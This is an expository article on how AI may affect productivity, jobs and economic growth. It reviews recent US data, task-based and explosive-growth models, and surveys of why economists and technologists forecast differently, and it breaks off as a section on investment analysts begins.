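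US productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but at only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Single quarters are noisy, and growth over the year to that quarter was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* puts average growth from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025 at 2.7%.

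Productivity has grown quite fast since 2023, but AI is a poor explanation for why this began then. In September 2023 only 3.7% of businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Many more have adopted it since, but productivity growth over the latest year was below the earlier average. Growth might still have been lower without AI. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) describes output per worker rising fast in a few industries that use AI heavily, while their payrolls shrink.

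### Jobs

When the Census Bureau asked businesses last winter how AI had affected their total employment over six months, 95.7% reported no change. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment* that slightly more of the rest reported an increase (2.3%) than a decrease (2.0%). The Yale Budget Lab found no meaningful change in the mix of occupations through March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely*.

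Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off about 1.6 million people a month. The count misses jobs that companies never advertised, and it includes any layoffs that companies blamed on AI but made for other reasons. The same economists estimate that data centres added 319,000 construction jobs relative to the normal trend over a slightly longer period.

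Young workers may be the exception. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, cites a Stanford study that found an employment shortfall of about 19% among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. This shortfall could easily go unnoticed in national totals, because the group is small and companies can shrink it without layoffs by hiring fewer people.

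Goldman's economists think most of the job losses from AI will come later, in a recession. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover in between. If AI follows this pattern, when it affects jobs will depend partly on when the next recession comes, and economists are not good at forecasting recessions.

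In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period runs until 2030, but new unemployment claims in November 2026 were near their lowest level on record.

### Altman on inertia

Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025, now says he misjudged the economy. TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) quotes him telling the podcaster David Senra in August 2026 that "the economy just has so much inertia". He said people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way, so "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". He was grateful for this because it would make the transition smoother.

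Altman offered himself as an example. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese digest of the interview, he thought in 2023 that GPT-4 would quickly upend the software industry. Three years later he still opens emails, copies and pastes, and keeps to-do lists by hand, although his company makes an AI agent that could do much of this.

Altman had drawn the same distinction in May, when he said that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects (Shopifreaks, *Sam Altman says AI is unlikely to cause a “jobs apocalypse”*, 2026). He has an obvious interest in calming people who fear for their jobs, but the employment figures so far are consistent with his view.

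### Will AI repeat electricity's delay?

Some of the reasons for electricity's delay apply much less to AI. A company that wants to use AI doesn't need a new building, and it already has computers and an internet connection. Unlike an electric motor, AI can also help with its own adoption, by writing some of the software that connects it to older systems.

AI use already seems to be spreading faster than electric motors did, which took about two decades to go from under 5% of factory power to half. The Census estimate of the share of US businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early autumn 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. If it kept rising by the same number of points each month, it would reach 50% in late 2029. An S-curve through the same two figures reaches 50% around the end of 2028. Either date would be five or six years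 after September 2023, when the share was 3.7%, though some of the rise since then comes from the broader wording of the Census question.

However, this comparison overstates AI adoption, because David's figures measure how much of a factory's power came from electricity, while the Census Bureau counts any business that used AI at all in the past two weeks. The closer equivalent is the share of work that AI assists, which was still about 6% at the end of 2025.

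Companies need to reorganise work to benefit from AI about as much as they did to benefit from electricity. An insurer that gives its clerks a chatbot and changes nothing else resembles the factory owner who kept the shafts and belts. Managers may also have reasons not to change. The political writer Richard Hanania lists eight reasons to keep employees whose work AI could do, starting with "to have people to boss around". Regulators and courts also move no faster for software than for other products.

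AI also keeps changing while companies adopt it, a problem that factory owners had to a lesser degree. A company that spends a year building procedures around one model's weaknesses may find that the next model doesn't have them. Some companies will sensibly wait, which delays the economic effects. But if AI becomes able to take over a whole job with little change to the work around it, much of the reorganisation could be unnecessary.

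Even if AI's delay matched that of an earlier technology, it is unclear when to start counting. Electricity's 40-year delay would give 2052 if counted from the deep-learning breakthroughs of 2012, and 2062 if counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022. The computer's 24-year delay would give 2036 and 2046. AI will probably take less time than electricity did because companies can buy and install it much more easily, but so far the evidence for a shorter delay comes from revenue and use, not productivity figures.

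## How economists turn assumptions about AI into growth forecasts

Economists' estimates of AI's effect run from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year to an economy growing by more than 30% a year. Part of that range comes from putting different numbers into the same equation, and the rest from models in which AI can also produce new ideas and more AI.

### The task-based formula

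The simplest approach treats the economy as a long list of tasks, such as answering customers' questions or laying bricks. Suppose a country spends $100 making everything it makes, and $5 of that goes on tasks that AI affects. If AI cuts the cost of those tasks by 14%, the country saves 70 cents. It can then make about 0.7% more with the same resources, which is a 0.7% gain in TFP. In general:

TFP gain ≈ affected tasks' share of the economy × average cost saving on them

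This is a version of Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten, and it is accurate for small changes in an efficient economy.

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu of MIT used the formula to forecast AI's effect over ten years:

1. AI could greatly speed up about 20% of the economy's tasks.
2. Using it would be profitable for 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of the economy.
3. It would save 27% of the labour cost of these tasks. Labour makes up 53.5% of their total cost, so the total falls by about 14%.
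4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

Aghion and Bunel's *AI and Growth* (2024) uses the same formula as Acemoglu but gets a result ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists both sets of inputs. The last column below shows what Acemoglu's 0.66% would have been if he had changed only the input in that row.

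| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's result with this change alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could speed up | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those where AI would pay | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving on labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | – |

On a log scale, the share of tasks that AI could speed up accounts for almost half of the tenfold difference, and the share of those tasks where using AI would be profitable accounts for another third.

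### Where the inputs came from

The 20% and 60% figures come from 2023 studies that measured different things. The 20% comes from researchers who judged whether a language model could greatly shorten each task. The 60% comes from a study of the abilities that work requires. It is a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is close to the share of GDP. A third study, also done task by task, found 18.5%. The most important input therefore depends largely on what counts as "exposed to AI", and not much on how capable people expect AI to become.

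Both forecasts base their profitability estimates on one 2024 study of computer vision, software that interprets images. It found that AI would pay for itself in 23% of vision tasks at the prices of the time. Acemoglu's calculation in effect holds that share fixed for ten years. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing gets 22% cheaper every year, which raises the share to about 50%. If computing got 50% cheaper every year, the share would be about 80%. Applying any of these percentages to language models is a guess.

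Economists estimate the labour saving from workplace studies. Acemoglu averaged a 14% gain for customer-service staff and a 40% gain for professionals using ChatGPT. Aghion and Bunel used the 25% gain that the customer-service staff reached after three months, and added a 56% gain from a study of programmers. All three studies date from 2023 and tested systems, now obsolete, that helped a person with one task at a time. Current agents can work alone for hours, but Imas notes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence, that they are too new to appear in the data.

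Newer systems should save more, but the old studies may also overstate AI's savings. Acemoglu points out that they covered easy-to-learn tasks, and he expects smaller savings on harder ones. His 0.66% is probably best read as an estimate of what the AI of 2023 would be worth if everyone who could profit from it at 2024 prices used it.

Productivity data don't yet show which forecast is closer. The effects so far are small, as Federal Reserve staff also find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). This fits Acemoglu's forecast slightly better, but most of a ten-year gain could still come late in the decade.

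The formula also counts only the savings from doing existing tasks more cheaply. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that this leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy. The gain is also one-off, because growth returns to its old rate once every firm has adopted AI. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare this to the light bulb, which stopped raising productivity once everyone had one. They contrast the light bulb with technologies that raise growth for much longer, and consider AI's effect on innovation a crucial open question.

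### Anthropic's scenarios

Economists working with Anthropic have applied the same formula to 2030. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* compares the modest scenario to the internet and calls the extreme one unprecedented.

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
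|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving where AI is in use | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP gain | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP gain | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

GDP rises much more than TFP because AI makes it worth building more machines and data centres. In the substantial scenario, investors increase the capital stock by about 14%. Capital earns 40% of income, so this adds roughly five points to GDP, on top of about three from TFP.

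How investors respond therefore matters as much as the AI itself. Korinek and colleagues assume a stronger response than five years of saving at historical rates would allow, arguing that investors around the world finance data centres and that builders can finish one in a year or two. For the same reason, Acemoglu's 0.66%, which is a TFP figure, can't be compared directly with a GDP forecast.

The scenarios leave out rapid progress in robotics, so all of the gains come from mental work. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports 2030 unemployment of 4.6% in the substantial scenario and nearly 12% in the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults. Running their median answers through the model produces results close to the substantial scenario.

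AI also speeds up research in this model, but the effect by 2030 is small. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. One reason is that research spending follows GDP, so a 32% larger economy does only about 32% more research. Another is that ideas get harder to find. Under the estimate used in the model, doubling research eventually raises the stock of ideas by 27%, and most of that increase takes decades. Korinek and colleagues think they have probably underestimated AI's effect on research, because their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

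### When firms can build workers

Forecasts of explosive growth usually give that feedback a much larger role. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asks whether world output will grow by more than 30% a year by 2100, which is how he defines explosive growth. At 30% a year, output doubles about every two and a half years.

Firms can build machines but not people. If the number of machines doubles and the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only about a third (2^0.4, assuming capital earns 40% of income). Each further doubling of machines is less worth paying for.

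If AI can do any job, firms can build workers as well as machines. Doubling the machines and AI workers doubles output. Some of the AI workers do research, and doubling that research eventually adds 27% to the stock of ideas. If output also rises in proportion to ideas, it ends up about 2.5 times as large. The economy can then double its machines and AI workers again in less time than the last doubling took.

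In a made-up example, an AI worker costs $100,000 to build and produces $100,000 of output a year. If firms reinvest 30% of that output in more AI workers and a tenth of the workers wear out each year, the AI workforce grows by 20% a year. If better ideas then double each worker's output, growth rises to 50% a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) identify three sources of faster growth: these increasing returns to scale, the rapid expansion of the AI workforce, and the jump in output from automating a lot of work quickly. They consider nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation, and conclude that none decisively rules out growth about ten times as fast as today's. They think such growth is plausible but are not confident it will happen.

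Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* replies that such results depend on knife-edge assumptions. That claim seems too strong for the example above. If land can't be expanded and always takes 10% of spending, doubling everything else still multiplies output by 2^0.9 × 1.27, or about 2.4. Land becomes a real obstacle only if its share of spending grows as everything else gets cheaper.

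Rapid growth may not require full automation either. In the model behind Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, which surprised Epoch AI's researchers. Growth above 30% requires automating 50–70% of tasks. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published by Asterisk, Besiroglu adds that growth has accelerated greatly before and that poorer countries have often grown at double-digit rates while catching up. Those countries were copying existing technology, so although their record shows that an economy can build factories and roads that fast, it doesn't show that the richest countries can.

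### Weak links

The main objection to explosive growth is that a few hard tasks can hold back everything else. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, suggest that growth may depend more on what is essential and hard to improve than on what an economy does well.

Suppose a team makes a product in ten consecutive steps that each take a day. If AI makes one step instant, the product still takes nine days.

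| Steps AI makes instant | Days per product | Output compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 5 | 2 times |
| 8 | 2 | 5 times |
| 9 | 1 | 10 times |

If AI took over one step a year, output would take five years to double, then grow fivefold in the next four. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains come late like this because AI first has to deal with the vast majority of the weak links.

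Real economies are more flexible than this team, because people can partly replace one task's output with another's. Economists measure that flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If AI makes half of all tasks 100 times cheaper, the standard model multiplies output by

[0.5 + 0.5 × (1/100)^(1−σ)]^(−1/(1−σ))

This comes to 2 times when σ is 0 (the team's case), 3.3 times when it is 0.5, 10 times as it approaches 1, and 50 times when it is 2. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, but report that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Forecasts for the same AI can therefore range from a moderate improvement to explosive growth, depending on the value of σ, which is poorly measured.

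Computers are the best historical evidence for a low value. Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), observes that a desk computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Despite that increase, US growth stayed at about 2% a year.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti build this idea into a full growth model, in which AI gradually automates both ordinary production and research. They find that a firm gains almost nothing when it first replaces a worker with a machine, because it switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, because machines improve much faster than people. Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the pair, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), puts automation's share of past growth at around half. Jones and Tonetti asked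 ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic".

The model eventually produces a growth explosion, but the date depends heavily on the scenario. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey says it implies output 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion that might become detectable sometime after 2100. In the fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor himself expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Past automation is weak evidence on this point, since earlier machines took over a few tasks at a time and AI may take over many at once.

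### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas think AI's capabilities are already exploding, but they expect fairly modest growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years, and 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. That is still well above the 2.5% that the median respondent in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expects by 2030.

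They recommend thinking about how rich people will be before working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, it would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. They write that growth theory permits this only if five assumptions all hold.

Forecasts of double-digit growth assume that AI will automate work quickly and throughout the economy. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt them. But growth can reach double digits long before automation is complete. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, it does so with AI doing 30% of the work and no help from better robots. The assumed speed is harder to defend, since AI's share of work in that scenario rises about twentyfold in three and a half years.

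For AI to raise growth a lot, people also have to keep spending heavily on whatever it automates, because GDP growth weights each product by its share of spending. If the output of automated products doubles in a year, it adds 50 percentage points to growth when those products make up half of spending, but only five when falling prices have cut their share to 5%. The rest of spending would go to what AI can't supply, such as messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and services people want from another person. An optimist can reply with Jones and Tonetti's assumption that firms automate the tasks where labour is most expensive. On this view, the more people spend on a bottleneck, the more a firm can earn by removing it, though the argument works better for messy jobs than for land.

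For AI to raise growth, people have to buy the extra output and firms have to invest in making it. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an economy where machines could make 10,000 units of fish and coconuts, but their owners want only 200 and nobody else can pay, so output falls. This result depends on the owners running out of things to want. They could sustain demand by buying new products or building more machines, and a government could do so by taxing them and giving the money to everyone else.

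Double-digit growth also requires that AI-driven cyber incidents not destroy too much value. Jones suggests that weak links may speed up AI's harms even as they slow its benefits, because breaking one link can stop the whole chain. Still, cyber damage looks like the weakest of the five objections to double-digit growth. To cut a year's growth from 15% to 10%, attacks would have to cost the US about $1.6 trillion of output, and defenders will have AI too.

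Finally, AI has to automate research and make technology improve explosively. Research that needs physical experiments may not speed up much. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports scenarios by Imas and co-authors that range from a doubling of scientific output in some fields to a 15-fold increase in computer science and statistics. However, a short burst of double-digit growth may not need faster research. Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches 15% growth almost entirely through cheaper work and more capital. Growth would fall back once AI had spread.

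Requiring all five assumptions to hold is too strict for one exceptional year, though more reasonable for a decade of such years. The assumptions also tend to hold or fail together, since an AI able to automate most jobs could probably automate a lot of research too. If each has a 60% chance, the chance that all five hold is therefore higher than the 8% it would be if they were independent.

Moll has bet $40,000 on a similar claim. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), his side loses if US real GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. His side has staked $240,000 against $60,000 from three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill. At those odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the chance of explosive growth is 20%, so they could take the bet while thinking such growth unlikely. Moll would win the bet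 if growth peaked at 12%, even though that would contradict his article.

### What dates the models imply

| Model | Result | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% more TFP in ten years | Horizon chosen in advance |
| Aghion and Bunel | 6.8% more TFP in ten years | Horizon chosen in advance |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 15% growth in 2030 | Assumed pace of AI |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Growth about ten times today's rate | Depends on when AI can replace most labour |
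| Jones and Tonetti | Explosion after 2100, or 13% growth by 2040 | Past automation, or a much faster scenario |
| Moll and Imas | Below 10% for 10–15 years | Judgement about five assumptions |

None of these models predicts when AI will be able to do a given job. Economists supply that date, or a pace of automation that implies it, and use the model to calculate the consequences. For example, in a model by Korinek and Suh, as summarised in Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), growth reaches about 18% a year if full automation takes 20 years. If it takes five, output doubles every four years, which is almost the same growth rate.

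Anthropic's scenarios are the easiest to compare with events, because they start from measurements. In mid-2026 AI affected about 14% of tasks, and people used it for roughly 10% of that work, or 1.4% of all work. To reach the 2030 figures, that share has to double about every 28 months in the modest scenario, every 14 months in the substantial one and every nine or ten months in the extreme one. It will take longer to tell the scenarios apart using GDP, since almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027.

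## Why technologists and economists do not converge

Technologists, here people who work at or close to AI companies and expect large effects soon, often forecast much faster economic growth than economists do. They may expect AI to improve faster. Or the two groups may agree about how fast AI will improve but disagree about how it would affect the economy, in which case better benchmarks won't resolve the disagreement.

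### Cunningham's collection

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham collected 14 forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. In 12 of them, AI adds less than three percentage points to annual growth, and in seven of those it adds less than one. The other two forecasts are 18% and 30%.

The two high figures come from models in which AI eventually automates all work. Cunningham (2025) notes in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* that most academic forecasts assume AI's capabilities don't grow, and concludes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

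The collection contains fewer independent opinions than it seems to. The International Monetary Fund's forecast for Europe reuses three of Acemoglu's inputs almost unchanged, and the European Central Bank's uses his formula. At the high end of the forecasts, Ege Erdil, the 30% model's lead author, says he doesn't personally expect US growth to average that much over the next ten years.

Published forecasts also can't fully test Cunningham's view, because each forecaster makes their own assumptions about both how capable AI becomes and how the economy responds. A better test is to ask many people to assume the same AI capabilities and see whether they still disagree about the economic response.

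### A survey that holds AI progress fixed

Karger and colleagues ran such a survey between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average. They report most results for the industry and policy groups together, as "AI experts".

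Respondents first forecast the economy as they actually expected it to turn out. They then forecast it again under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
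- **Rapid:** AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. It surpasses all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but businesses don't have to have adopted it. The median forecasts of annual US growth were:

| Group | 2025–2029, as expected | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, as expected | 2045–2049, rapid |
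|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Karger and colleagues report that economists forecast 2.5% growth, or around 4% if AI progress is rapid. The 2.5% figure is already above most official and private forecasts, which are near 2%. In the rapid scenario, economists also expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

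Economists and AI experts hardly differ about how likely rapid progress is. The middle half of economists put the chance at 7% to 20%, and the middle half of AI experts put it at 5% to 20%. They differ more about its consequences, and their median forecasts for the late 2040s are almost two percentage points apart.

Forecasts differ more within each group than between groups. For 2025–2029, the four groups' median forecasts under rapid progress range from 3.3% to 3.7%, while the middle half of economists' forecasts ranges from 2.9% to 4.5%.

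### Where economists' disagreement comes from

Karger and colleagues also measured how much each kind of disagreement matters. They pooled the economists' probability distributions for growth in 2025–2029 and divided the variance, a measure of spread, into four parts.

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
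| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in the economists' forecasts reflects each economist's own stated uncertainty. The rest is disagreement between economists, and about 98% of that concerns how fast the economy would grow at a given level of AI progress. The result is nearly the same for the late 2040s.

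Disagreement about AI progress has so little effect on these economists' growth forecasts because they expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 5% chance and another gives it 20%, and both think it would add one point. Their forecasts then differ by only 0.15 points. If both thought it would add 15 points, their forecasts would differ by 2.25 points. The 0.3% figure therefore applies to people who already doubt that AI could transform growth. The date of capable AI would matter far more among people who expect it to cause explosive growth.

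The 16.1% probably overstates disagreement about AI's effects. Two economists who both assume slow AI progress may still forecast different growth because they disagree about immigration, ageing or trade. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may also have imagined different AIs when reading the same scenario. Those who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

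Still, for economists, the survey is good evidence against Cunningham's view. When asked to assume AI and robots that outperform people at most tasks, the median economist expects 3.5% growth two decades later. The 18% forecast in Cunningham's collection assumes full automation, which is a stronger assumption, but not strong enough to explain a fivefold difference in growth. Coey attributes most of the divide to weak links, which economists treat as serious limits on growth.

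Expectations of faster AI progress have not changed the economic forecasts much. LEAP panelists surveyed in February 2026 thought the rapid scenario more likely than Karger and colleagues' respondents had, but made similar economic forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in a later round, the median expert expected 5% growth in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%.

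### Anthropic's staff and the American public

Karger and colleagues' sample included only 27 people from AI companies, and they acknowledge that it may have missed the most optimistic technologists. Anthropic has since published a much larger survey of its own staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of 1,334 employees, whom the company polled in August, with those of the 10,980 US adults in Korinek and colleagues' survey, run by the research firm Morning Consult.

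| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| Say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% | 59% |
| Growth in 2030 implied by the median respondent's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

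(The second and third rows cover only adults with jobs, and the fourth only adults who use AI at work.)

These results fit Cunningham's view better. Staff and the public rate AI's present abilities about equally, according to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the full report. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues infer that the two groups share much the same theory of the labour market but have had different experiences of AI.

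However, the survey compares technologists with the public, not with economists. Sacher and colleagues also calculated the growth rates in the last row by running each person's answers through Korinek and colleagues' model, so respondents did not forecast those rates themselves. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly for a growth forecast, the median was 2.4%. Their sample was different and their figure was a five-year average, but those differences seem too small to explain a three-point gap. More likely, most people either don't accept the model's economics or haven't worked out what their views on AI imply for growth.

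Beliefs about time savings contribute most to the gap between 5.4% and 17.1%. Anthropic's staff may well be right about their own work and still be a poor guide to everyone else's, since an AI company does a lot of programming, where AI helps most. The survey format may also have widened the gap slightly. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", and the analysis excluded them. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

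### Attempts at persuasion

Hearing each other's arguments may not be enough to make technologists and economists agree. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts had an incentive to be accurate and a chance to argue with each other, but they disagreed more about AI than about any other subject, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*.

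In one tournament question, superforecasters and AI experts estimated the chance that economic growth would exceed 15% in at least one year before 2100. The superforecasters' median fell from 5% to 2.5% during the tournament, while the AI experts' stayed at 25%. In a later exercise, participants each spent 20 to 80 hours on the issues, and their views did not converge either.

### Different starting beliefs

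People who start with very different probabilities can continue to disagree widely even if they agree about what every new piece of evidence means. Suppose one person gives explosive growth a 25% chance and another gives it 2.5%. They then see evidence that both consider more likely if explosive growth is coming than if it isn't. The table shows their new probabilities, depending on how many times more likely they consider the evidence.

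| How many times more likely | Starts at 25% | Starts at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 7% |
| 10 | 77% | 20% |
| 100 | 97% | 72% |

The gap grows from 22.5 points before the evidence to 43 points after the weakest evidence, and it narrows only when the evidence is overwhelming. Failing to converge therefore doesn't show that anyone is being unreasonable.

Economists and technologists seem to rely on different evidence. Economists in Karger and colleagues' survey often cited historical averages and the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity. Technologists give more weight to recent trends in AI. The survey may have led economists to rely more on history, because its forecasting page prominently displayed historical data.

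But different starting beliefs can't fully explain the tournament's result. If both groups had found the arguments equally strong, whatever halved the superforecasters' 5% estimate would also have lowered the experts' 25% to about 14%. The experts' median didn't move, so the two groups probably also disagreed about how strong the arguments were.

### Knowledge, incentives and selection

Technologists and economists may disagree because neither group knows enough about the other's subject. In *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, Krugman writes that economists in general don't know enough about the technology to make an informed judgement, and that technologists "aren't great at economics". If economists forecast slow AI progress, this may explain why. It explains their forecasts for the rapid scenario less well, because the survey specified what AI could do in that scenario.

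AI companies raise money on the promise of large effects, and many of their staff own shares, while an economist who forecasts growth without historical precedent risks looking foolish in front of colleagues. But an employer doesn't fully determine a person's views. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said at Harvard in September 2026 that current models, used as people use them now, could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. That would be a very large gain by historical standards, but far below the 17.1% growth that his colleagues' answers imply. According to 赵's Chinese report of the event, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, he explained the lack of a visible effect so far much as an academic economist would, by the cost of reorganising companies and their data.

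Selection probably matters more, because people who expect AI to change everything are more likely to join an AI company. If an economist comes to agree with them and joins one, a later survey counts that person as a technologist. The gap between the two groups could therefore stay the same even as individuals change their minds.

Survey respondents are also self-selected. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the questions. Only two economists in the final sample came from their list of well-known economists. An economist willing to spend a working day on questions about AI probably takes it more seriously than one who isn't. If so, economists as a whole may be even further from the technologists than the economists who responded. Karger and colleagues adjusted for experience and location, but that wouldn't correct for this bias.

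### Weak evidence

Clearer data would settle these differences. Fortune (2026) reports that Daron Acemoglu sees little evidence of wide AI adoption beyond coding and notes that employment in customer service has barely changed. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford expects substantially larger productivity gains than Acemoglu does. Both are leading economists with access to the same statistics, so a difference in training can't explain their disagreement.

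Growth figures for the next few years may do little to settle the disagreement. For 2025–2029, economists' typical range for growth (from the 10th to the 90th percentile) is 1.0% to 4.0% overall and 1.2% to 5.5% if AI progress is rapid. Average growth of 3% would fall well within both ranges. As with forecasts of AGI, one year of 15% growth would be much stronger evidence than several years of ordinary growth.

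Technologists and economists seem to still disagree mostly because the evidence is weak and they start from different beliefs. Direct measures of how AI changes work would be more useful than national growth figures, since they could show whether the bottlenecks that economists expect appear. For example, researchers could track whether companies that have used AI for several years keep finding new tasks for it or stop at the same few.

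### A position between the two

Some researchers accept much of what technologists say about AI and much of what economists say about its effects. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan do so in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They think AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, though they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. But they expect AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast its capabilities improve.

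They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. This would help explain why technologists and economists reach such different conclusions about the same systems. A programmer whose tests run automatically sees AI finish a day's work in minutes, while a manager who has to judge whether a business plan is any good sees a much smaller gain.

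The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues similarly give moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance on average, yet their median growth forecast barely differs from the recent trend. This position depends on organisations remaining slow to change even when AI becomes much better at open-ended work. That is plausible for hospitals and government departments, which are hard to replace, but less certain in industries where a new company can build its whole operation around AI and take customers from firms that don't change.

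## How investment analysts forecast AI spending and returns

Cloud companies must pay for data centres before they know how quickly their customers will change. Analysts at banks, funds and research firms forecast how much these companies will spend, when customers will pay for the computing, and what the future profits are worth today.

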